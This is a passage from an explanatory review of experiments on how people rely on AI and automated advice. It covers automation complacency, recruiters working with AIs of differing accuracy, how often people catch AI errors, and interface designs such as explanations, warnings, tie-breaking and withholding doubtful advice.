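In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), participants in two studies did a manual flight task while watching several simulated aircraft displays for failures. The more reliable the system was, the more they trusted it and the worse they monitored it. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which also got worse as they gained experience with the system. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored worse overall.

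These participants had to notice a failure without any prompt while they were busy with something else. Monitoring was worst on the most demanding displays, so the effect may be smaller for someone who considers one piece of advice at a time.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined results from many experiments on automated alarms. As alarms became more trustworthy, people more often followed the system without checking, both when it gave an alarm (estimated slope 0.74) and when it did not (0.89). They also cross-checked less, with estimated slopes of −0.52 and −0.90.

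If these slopes are in percentage points, people check a system about 9 points less when its silence becomes 10 points more reliable. That drop is far too small to cancel the gain in reliability in the examples above. In the small upgrade, the AI's error rate falls by 3 points, and uncaught errors rise only if the catch rate falls by more than 17 points. Schuler's steepest slope predicts that checking falls by about 3 points. However, a straight line fitted across many experiments could miss a sharper drop near perfect reliability, and people who check a case can still miss the error.

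### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI can lead to worse decisions. In his model, a person can either accept the AI's answer or make an effort that guarantees the right one. They make the effort only if the AI's chance of being wrong is high enough to justify it. Suppose that threshold is 10%. If the AI is 85% likely to be right, the person does the work and is always right. If it is 92% likely to be right, the person accepts its answer and is right 92% of the time. Accuracy therefore drops when the AI becomes good enough for the person to stop making the effort, and recovers only as the AI approaches perfection.

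The drop is this large because, in the model, effort always produces the right answer. Extra effort by a person who is only moderately accurate would add less to a good AI.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who decided which applicants for a software job to interview. They were to judge only mathematical ability. He built the applications from a survey that had measured people's mathematical skills, so he knew the correct answers. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time. He told recruiters how accurate their AI was and gave them feedback on 12 practice applications, eight of them with the AI. These are the estimates for the 32 applications that followed:

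| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, a clearly significant difference, but they did not click on significantly more of the applicants' details.

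The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The difference in correct decisions was one point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's conclusion relies on a second measure that also gives credit for confidence in right answers. On that measure, recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further adjustments). Big Think simply reports that recruiters with the higher-quality AI "were worse than recruiters with lower-quality AI".

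Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI could also have scored about 10 points higher by accepting every recommendation. Their main problem was therefore rejecting good advice, even if they paid too little attention.

Dell'Acqua does not split the results by whether the AI was right, but his averages allow a rough estimate. When there are only two possible answers, the share of all cases on which people follow wrong advice is

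uncaught errors = (follow rate − accuracy + e) / 2

| | AI error rate | Accuracy when AI is right (q1) | Catch rate (q0) | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate AI | 25% | 69% | 95% | 1% |
| 85% accurate AI | 15% | 78% | 52% | 7% |

By this estimate, recruiters accepted several times as many errors from the better AI, as with the small upgrade above. Average accuracy barely changed because they also accepted more of its right advice.

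It is less clear that lower effort was the cause. A catch rate of 95% is surprisingly high for people who were right only 72% of the time without AI. The weaker AI's mistakes may have been easy to spot, in which case recruiters would have caught most of them without being especially alert. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how recruiters without AI did on the cases each AI got wrong.

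Most of the weaker AI's advantage came from more experienced recruiters. They also gained less from the near-perfect AI, 11 points compared with 17 for less experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua attributes both results to their greater willingness to depart from the AI's advice, which helps only if the advice is often wrong.

### At what reliability does automation stop helping?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated that automation makes people's performance worse when its reliability is below about 70%. They based this on an informal review of studies in which people knew the automation was imperfect and could see the same raw information as the automation.

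Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis more rigorously in *Separation Management*, using 12 studies, for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They estimated a crossover at 65% reliability (95% confidence interval: 39% to 72%).

A crossover at 65% means a break-even error rate of 35%. If performance is measured as accuracy, the harm from wrong advice is then nearly twice the benefit from right advice. The confidence interval for this ratio runs from about two-thirds to 2.6. Comparing studies whose AIs differed in reliability avoids assuming that people respond to every AI in the same way, but the studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

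People don't fully adjust how much they depend on automation to how reliable it is. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, they depend on it less as its reliability falls, but may keep depending on it below about 75% reliability, even when they would do better by ignoring it. When the automation is more reliable than the person, the team does better than the person alone but worse than it would by depending on the automation completely.

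An AI's measured reliability depends on which cases are counted. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether a tool that predicts when aircraft will come too close together was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. It passed the 65% mark only if they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly left unflagged. Many of these pairs are nowhere near each other, so counting them makes the tool look reliable but gives a controller no useful information.

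### Can people adjust to the AI they have?

In Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers's *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, people adjusted well to the AI's accuracy. The 132 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and clocks. The researchers trained an image classifier for three different lengths of time, which produced one version less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Each participant used one version on 192 images and sorted another 64 without help.

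All three versions of the AI raised people's accuracy, and the better versions raised it more. Participants using the worst version were more accurate than both the AI alone and people working alone. With all three versions, participants came close to the score they would have reached by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that their participants showed no automation bias. They tested this by comparing the team's accuracy with that of someone who accepts every AI answer. The result rules out complete dependence, but participants could still have followed some wrong answers that they would have avoided alone. The comparison also cannot show whether participants caught a smaller share of the AI's errors as it improved.

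It probably helped that people are experts at recognising everyday objects, and that participants rated their confidence in every answer and learned the correct answer after each image. Bailey and Scerbo's participants had a harder job because they were looking for rare failures while doing another task.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how people adjust to language models in a live trivia tournament, where 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents. The 16 agents answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. On one type of question, an agent could answer for the team without permission, but the team could silence it for the rest of the game. Teams were less likely to silence agents that had been performing well, and recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they silenced an agent.

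Silencing agents raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. Those eight gained 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. But 73% of the decisions to silence an agent came too late, often after the agent had lost the team points.

On another type of question, teams gave their own answer and then saw suggestions from two agents. By the researchers' count, teams failed to adopt right suggestions in 3.9% of cases and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. But when one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. An extra AI opinion can therefore make a team's mistake harder to correct if the AI makes the same one.

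This tournament doesn't show the effect of reliability alone. Teams drafted their agents, with weaker teams choosing first, so the agents' accuracy was confounded with their teammates' skill. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far less capable than current ones. With an agent that is almost always right, people would have many fewer recent mistakes to learn from.

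### Are some errors easier to catch?

Two AIs with the same error rate can leave people with very different numbers of uncaught errors. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that supports Alzheimer's research. Players watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judge whether the blood is flowing or stalled.

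Each participant judged 40 videos alone and later another 40 with a simulated AI that was right on exactly 30. The researchers varied only the kind of error the AI made. Working alone, people recognised flowing vessels 75% of the time and stalled ones 57% of the time, so they were better placed to catch the AI's false alarms than its missed stalls.

The table estimates harm by assuming that the AI's errors were no harder than other videos of the same type:

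| AI's 10 errors | Estimated p0 | Catch rate (q0) | H | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 missed stalls, 1 false alarm | 58% | 48% | 10 | 13% |
| 5 of each | 66% | 56% | 10 | 11% |
| 1 missed stall, 9 false alarms | 75% | 68% | 7 | 8% |

People caught significantly more errors when the AI mostly made false alarms than when it mostly missed stalls. By these estimates, most of that difference existed before they saw any advice, because people in the false-alarm group were more often correct on their own. The harm was similar in all three groups. People did not need to understand the AI's weaknesses to catch more errors, since most participants in every group thought it made both kinds of error equally often.

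Average accuracy rose from 68% to 77% with the AI that mostly made false alarms, and from 66% to 72% with each of the other AIs. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Among the 33 players of intermediate skill, only those whose AI mostly made false alarms improved significantly, from 70% to 80%.

A developer can often trade false alarms for missed cases, or the reverse, by changing how sure an AI must be before it raises an alarm. Inkpen and colleagues' results suggest favoring the type of error that people are good at catching. The developer must also consider how much harm each type does, since a missed disease is usually worse than an unnecessary test.

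If a new version of an AI mainly removes mistakes that people would have caught anyway, the team's accuracy improves less than the AI's own accuracy. In the earlier example with 10 easy and 10 hard errors, removing the easy ones halves the AI's error rate but prevents only one uncaught error, while removing the hard ones would prevent seven.

Some evidence suggests that the remaining errors will be hard for people to catch. In the photograph experiment, the classifiers tended to do badly on images that people were also unsure about. But the experiment did not follow people's responses to particular errors from one version to the next, so it cannot show how much the catch rate would fall for this reason.

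### When an update brings new errors

People who use an AI for a long time can learn where it fails. In their work on backward compatibility, Bansal and colleagues imagine the doctor in the hospital readmission example using an AI that is 95% accurate. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she has no reason to expect those mistakes.

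If the doctor misses all the new version's errors, 2% of her patients are affected. By the uncaught-error formula, the share with the old version was 5% × (1 − q0), where q0 is the fraction of its errors she caught. The update therefore does harm, by letting more errors through, if she used to catch more than 60% of the old version's errors.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game in which workers decided whether boxes were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and its errors followed a rule that workers could learn, such as being wrong on every blue square. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also get a guaranteed correct answer by giving up the chance of a reward on that box.

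Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting all his advice earned nothing on average. A player who knew the rule could accept only the 80% of his advice that was right and earn an average of 3.2 cents per box. Halfway through the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for some players.

If the update only removed errors, for example by limiting them to small blue squares, players did better than those with no update. If it introduced a new kind of error, they did worse than those with no update, even though Marvin, the AI, was more accurate.

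This happens because accepting wrong advice loses 16 cents, while accepting correct advice earns 4. Suppose all of the new errors, on 15% of boxes, fall where the player has learned to trust Marvin. A player who keeps following the old rule then accepts correct advice on 65% of boxes and wrong advice on 15%, which earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 0.2 cents per box. Earnings fall by more than 90% until the player learns the new rule. The game made mistakes expensive and errors predictable, so the loss would be smaller where people knew less about the old AI's errors to begin with.

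Ordinary training can produce this kind of update. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, the older on 200 examples and the newer on 5,000. The newer models were more accurate overall, but were correct on only 40% to 76% of the cases the older ones had got right.

Developers can reduce the problem by adding an extra penalty during training when the new model is wrong on a case that the old one got right. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible with what people have learned but can lower accuracy. In these tests, developers could often avoid some new errors with little loss of accuracy.

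### Teams whose AI is better than the person

As AI improves, more teams will have an AI that is more accurate than the person. Vaccaro and colleagues split the results of their 2024 meta-analysis by whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, teams scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone. Where the AI was better, teams scored 0.54 below the AI alone, but still 0.74 above people alone.

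The second pair of figures suggests that when the AI was better than the person, the team scored a little more than halfway between the person and the AI. People could reach that score by following some of the AI's advice, even if they weren't good at judging which advice to follow. The results are harder to explain this way when the person was better than the AI, because those teams outscored the person, and an average of two scores can't exceed the higher one. Those people must have followed the AI more often when it could correct them than when it would mislead them.

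The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, used different tasks and people, so they don't show what would happen to one team if its AI improved. The effects also varied greatly between experiments. Showing the AI's confidence or explanations made no significant difference on average.

The type of task did make a statistically significant difference. When making decisions, teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. When creating content such as text or images, they did better by 0.19, though that gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between people and the AI in advance, so there is little evidence on whether that works better.

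In Vaccaro and colleagues' later meta-analysis of generative AI, human-AI teams still performed worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, so more capable AI had not removed that gap.

### When does a human check stop adding accuracy?

To beat the AI alone, people must correct more errors than they introduce, which leaves them less room for mistakes as the AI improves:

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Share of right answers people can spoil before the check lowers accuracy |
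|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 120 | 15% |
| 5% | 20% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 20% | 2 | 0.2% |

If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and all mistakes are equally serious, a person who overrules one in 400 of its right answers does more harm than good. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment overruled right answers far more often than that. Those with the 85% accurate AI overruled about a fifth of its right recommendations, by the estimate above.

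Reviewers also have to look at more cases for each error they correct, from about 8 in the top row of the table to 500 in the bottom row. It becomes harder to tell whether they are still catching errors, because any test of them will contain few.

Even where the AI's errors are no more serious than the person's, there are reasons other than accuracy to keep a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues mention legal and ethical limits on full automation, as well as cases where an AI does not share human values. Schuler notes that the human operator is ultimately responsible for the outcome.

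People may also know things that the AI doesn't. Dell'Acqua points out that job applicants can use websites to tailor their CVs to screening software, and that firms may want a recruiter to tell these applicants from qualified ones. An AI's accuracy on past applications would not reflect this problem, because applicants change their behaviour once they know how the software works.

These reasons call for different kinds of human involvement. A person who rarely disagrees with the AI can meet a legal duty to have someone accept responsibility, but may be blamed for errors they had little chance of noticing. If the purpose is safety, the person has to catch errors. A reviewer who catches 20% of them leaves 80% of the danger, and a manager who assumes that someone is checking may see less need for other safeguards.

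## Can the harm be reduced without losing the benefit?

Researchers have tried to help people catch more AI errors by explaining the AI's answer, hiding it, warning that it may be wrong, or making people think first. Many of these changes reduce over-reliance, but so would ignoring all advice, which would also lose the benefit of correct advice. So we need to know what each change does when the AI is right as well as when it is wrong.

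The break-even formula can also compare two ways of giving advice. Suppose a new display raises accuracy by a points when the AI is right and lowers it by b points when the AI is wrong. Average accuracy will be higher with the new display than with the old one if the AI's error rate is below a / (a + b). A display that only makes people more willing to take advice will usually have these effects, and one that only makes them warier will have the opposite effects.

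### Do explanations reveal the AI's mistakes?

In experiments by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, explanations mostly led people to accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong, although a bad explanation might reveal that an answer is wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found much the same with a recent model. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was wrong for a quarter of the cars. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another group also saw the verdicts the model reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with an explanation for each of the three verdicts.

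| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The fuller display raised accuracy by 5.1 points. People gained 7.2 points by following more right advice and lost 2.1 by following more wrong advice. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong hardly changed, with d′ rising from 0.31 to 0.38 when calculated over all decisions. They would have scored higher still, at 75%, by accepting all the advice. The loss is less certain than the gain, because responses to wrong advice did not differ significantly across the experiment's four displays.

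On cars where the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them made people follow right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation. But agreement was no evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was wrong on a quarter of them whether or not the verdicts agreed.

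Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations fail to reduce over-reliance when checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and for some participants it also highlighted its path through the maze. The highlighted path did not measurably reduce over-reliance in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance and raised overall accuracy, so people were not simply rejecting more advice whether it was right or wrong.

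The explanation also had to be easy to use. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. In a small test of a very easy explanation, the path turned blue after an illegal move, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

Few real explanations make mistakes as easy to find as these did. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the path would find the mistake. A language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong answer without obviously breaking a rule.

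Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested arguments of this kind. They asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some participants saw an explanation from ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model), which reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. Others saw ten Wikipedia passages, both the passages and the explanation, or a pair of ChatGPT arguments for and against the claim. The table splits all the results by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right:

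| | AI right | AI wrong | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% | – | – |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 26 | 14 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 18 | −5 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 26 | 6 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 12 | −7 |

The explanation brought a large benefit and a large harm. Presenting arguments for both sides removed the harm but also more than half of the benefit, because people had to work out which argument was better. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim but repeated that he was third when arguing for it, and some participants believed the argument for it.

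With only 16 people per group, the differences on claims where the AI was wrong have standard errors of 8 or 9 points. The negative values of H may therefore be due to chance, and the 14-point harm could be much smaller or larger. The 21-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments is better supported.

When people did overrule a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled a claim false but then gave facts that supported the claim. A more capable model's explanations would probably contain fewer contradictions, which could make its remaining errors harder to catch.

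### Does it help to show evidence without a verdict?

People who read the Wikipedia passages in that experiment were almost as accurate overall as people who read ChatGPT's explanation (73% against 74%), and the passages did no measurable harm. By the formula above, the explanation should give the higher average only if the AI is wrong on fewer than about 30% of claims (8 / (8 + 19)). But people spent two and a half minutes on each claim with the passages, compared with one minute with the explanation.

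Jain and colleagues tested the same idea on the factual sentences described earlier, concentrating on the 280 where their AI fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Each step produced a separate piece of text, so the researchers could show people some pieces and hide others. They compared nine displays with unaided work, using a different group of about 72 people for each.

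| | AI right | AI wrong | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 71.3% | 61.5% | – | – |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 8.0 | −2.5 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | about 15 | about 17 |

The 45% follows from the other figures, since people with this display were right on 69.8% of the sentences overall and the AI was right on 60.5%.

Adding the reasoning and verdicts nearly doubled the benefit but created a large harm. Because the AI was wrong on almost 40% of these sentences, the display with evidence alone gave the better average, 73.3%. The fuller display would give the higher average if the AI were wrong on fewer than about 26% of sentences and people responded in the same way. That threshold is close to the AI's 30% error rate in Si and colleagues' experiment, which used different claims and a different AI.

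Evidence may help even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because people can still use a good source that the AI has misread. But the selection of evidence also mattered, since search results without the selected quotations did not measurably help or harm people. Neither did a display that argued for both possible verdicts, perhaps because it contained so much text that people ignored it.

The AI's opinion may still influence people when its verdict is hidden. Shi and colleagues also showed people candidate answers without revealing which one the AI preferred, yet people caught fewer of the AI's errors, possibly because each candidate came with a persuasive reason.

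The results for evidence alone are promising but uncertain. Its benefit on sentences where the AI was right was statistically significant, but its small benefit where the AI was wrong was not. The second estimate probably has a standard error of about 4 points, so a true harm of 5 points is possible. Evidence alone was also the only one of the nine displays to raise overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). With nine displays tested, at least one would show an improvement that large by chance roughly one time in ten. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

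In a later wave, evidence alone no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. By then, many participants had practised fact-checking, and unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. A display that contained everything, including the AI's confidence, significantly lowered accuracy, to 70.0%.

This fits the earlier point that more accurate people have less to gain from advice and more to lose. Practice may not fully explain the improvement, because the mix of participants could also have changed between waves.

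The later results also cast doubt on the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% that Jain and colleagues reported for combining the AI's confident verdicts with people's answers on the other sentences. The 89.3% came from unaided people in the first wave, and the 91.3% came from people with evidence in a later wave that earlier participants could join. Within the last wave, the scores were 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. Much of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice.

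### Do friction and warnings make people more selective?

Another approach is *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can use the AI's answer, for instance by making them wait for it or commit to their own answer first. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced reliance on both wrong and right advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which could make such designs hard to keep in a product people choose to use.

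Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three milder measures with ordinary advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered two law-school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave an answer, saw advice that the researchers had randomly made good or bad, and answered again. One group saw a sentence reminding them to verify the advice. Another saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence. A third saw an argument or calculation without the final answer.

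These are the results for the law-school questions when the advice differed from a person's first answer. The d′ values follow from the two adoption rates:

| | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

All three measures made people less likely to adopt wrong advice, but highlighting did so mostly by making them warier of advice in general. It cut the adoption of right advice by 14 points and of wrong advice by 18. Even if every switch to wrong advice replaced a right answer, highlighting would raise accuracy only when more than 44% of disagreements involved wrong advice. It also led people to rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

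The reminder was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio between the two adoption rates (p = 0.04). It is surprising that one fixed sentence would make people better at judging logical arguments, and the effect may not be real, because the result comes from two questions and Bo and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The reminder also did not significantly improve the same ratio for the jars. People may also stop noticing a warning that never changes.

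None of the measures significantly changed how many law-school questions people finally got right. One reason may be that only 36% of first answers were right, so many people who adopted wrong advice were probably replacing one wrong answer with another. The study counts this as over-reliance, but it doesn't lower accuracy.

With the jars, leaving the answer unstated made people rely less on both helpful and unhelpful advice. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, the share of people who followed helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share for unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. The d′ was almost the same as with ordinary advice, about 0.3 in each case. People also spent longer on the advice, because they had to finish the calculation to find out what it recommended.

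Telling people how often an AI fails may work better than a general reminder. In Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students sorted images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI was wrong on 10 of 60 images, always the ones with 40% dark cells. On those images, students made these errors:

| What students learned about the AI | Errors when the AI was wrong |
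|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |

The second and third messages contain the same information, and the difference between their results was not statistically significant. The clearest difference was between students who were told that 20% of the advice was wrong and those who were told nothing. It appeared in the second half of the task, after the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more. Afterwards, the uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate quite accurately, at 22%. They had noticed that it made mistakes but still followed much of its wrong advice.

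This experiment shows little about how much of the AI's benefit a warning removes, because the students hardly needed the AI. When its advice was right, they made errors on at most 7% of any type of image, with or without a warning. A warning that made them ignore the AI entirely would have looked like a success, but on a harder task it might have removed most of the benefit. In a third experiment, Vicente and Matute added a group without AI and found that people with AI help still made more errors than that group, even though a warning had given some protection.

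Paying people to be accurate has had mixed results. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong exits when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. But Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy, and it didn't prevent the harm. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided people.

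Differences in measurement could explain part of this conflict. The maze experiment measured how often people accepted wrong advice, but did not test how the bonus affected people working without AI. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the bonus raised unaided people's accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. As with Shaw and Nave's incentives and feedback, people can catch more wrong advice because they put more effort into the task itself, even if the advice does just as much harm.

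### What if people never see the advice?

In the tie-breaking method of Berger and colleagues, described in the opening section, neither the first person nor the tie-breaker sees the AI's answer, so it cannot sway them. They only have to judge the case.

For questions with two possible answers, we can work out what to expect. When the AI is right, the final answer is wrong only if both people are wrong. When the AI is wrong, the final answer is right only if both people are right. If the two people's mistakes are independent, assisted accuracy is

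q1 = 1 − (1 − p1)²

q0 = p0²

Subtracting unaided accuracy gives the benefit and harm:

B = p1 × (1 − p1)

H = p0 × (1 − p0)

If people are equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong, B and H are equal, and tie-breaking raises the average whenever the AI is right more than half the time. But the harm is zero only if people are always right or always wrong on the cases where the AI is wrong. The method keeps the AI from influencing people, yet it still gives the AI a vote, and when that vote is wrong, both people must be right to outvote it.

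The unaided accuracies in Berger and colleagues' data were about 73% and 57%. For these accuracies, the formulas predict a benefit of 20 points and a harm of 25, but the measured values were about 16 and 17. The measured values are probably smaller because people tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so the second person adds less than an independent judge would.

The difference from ordinary advice lies in how each method settles disagreements:

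| Final answer right when | Ordinary advice | Tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right and the first person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong and the first person right | 80% | 47% |

A tie-breaker has no first answer to defend, unlike someone who receives advice. Tie-breaking raised average accuracy by about 4.5 points compared with ordinary advice. Accuracy was 10.4 points higher when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong.

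These two figures imply that tie-breaking gives the higher average as long as the AI is wrong on fewer than about 47% of cases. In the ten datasets, the AI was wrong on 23%. At that error rate, ordinary advice is better if mistakes on cases the AI gets wrong are more than about three times as serious as mistakes on other cases. Tie-breaking would therefore suit a task where the aim is to get as many cases right as possible, but would be a poor choice where people are there mainly to catch the AI's errors.

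It also takes more work, because a second person had to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The benefit depends on how accurate the tie-breaker is. When Berger and colleagues sorted people by their unaided accuracy, weak performers did 17 points better than with ordinary advice if the tie-breaker was from the top third, and 1 point worse if from the bottom third. Strong performers gained 5.6 points with a strong tie-breaker and lost 2.9 with a weak one. A hospital could therefore have junior staff judge every case and call on a senior doctor only for disagreements.

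Adding explanations to ordinary advice did not usually make it as effective as tie-breaking. Tie-breaking was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice, about equal in two, and less accurate in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, where the tie-breaker was little better than chance.

Berger and colleagues used judgments from earlier experiments to calculate what every possible pair of people would have decided, rather than running the method live. A real tie-breaker might behave differently, because being called in would reveal that a colleague and the AI had disagreed. The tie-breaker might take more care or try to guess which side the AI was on.

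### When should the AI stay silent?

An AI could also give advice only when it is likely to help, as Wolczynski and colleagues proposed. Withholding advice removes both its harm and its benefit, so it improves team performance in cases where the AI's error rate is above people's break-even rate.

The second made-up team from the opening section, which gains 10 points from right advice and loses 17 from wrong advice, shows how much this could achieve. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 of 100 cases and can identify 20 doubtful cases that contain 12 of those errors:

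| | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on all 100 cases | 8.0 | 3.4 | +4.6 |
| Silence on the 20 doubtful cases | 7.2 | 1.4 | +5.8 |

If the AI stays silent on the doubtful cases, the team avoids 60% of the loss and gives up only 10% of the gain. Silence would barely change the first made-up team's results, because that team's break-even rate of 58% is almost the same as the AI's error rate on those cases. When an AI should stay silent therefore depends on how people respond to its advice, as well as on how likely the advice is to be wrong.

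The AI could change what it shows instead of saying nothing. Si and colleagues suggest giving people an explanation when the AI is likely to be right and the source passages when it is likely to be wrong. The results above suggest switching to the source passages alone once the chance of an error passes roughly 26% to 30%, although that threshold will vary with the task and the people.

Jain and colleagues tried a version of this in their last wave, choosing between displays according to the AI's confidence. This was no more accurate than using a single display for sentences where the AI was uncertain and the AI's own verdict for the rest. They suggest that the fuller displays were not useful, because the AI alone did better than assisted people on the sentences where it was confident.

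An AI can also mislead people by giving no advice, as may have happened when the mammogram software left cancers unmarked. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* raises the possibility of showing the separate photograph and specification verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement does not reassure people. But users might soon learn that the separate verdicts are hidden when they agree. An AI that withholds advice should therefore make clear that it has no reliable answer.

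All these selective methods depend on the AI recognising when its advice is doubtful. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the models were often confident when they were wrong. Such errors would still reach people as ordinary advice, and people might check it less if they had learned that the AI gives advice only when it is confident.
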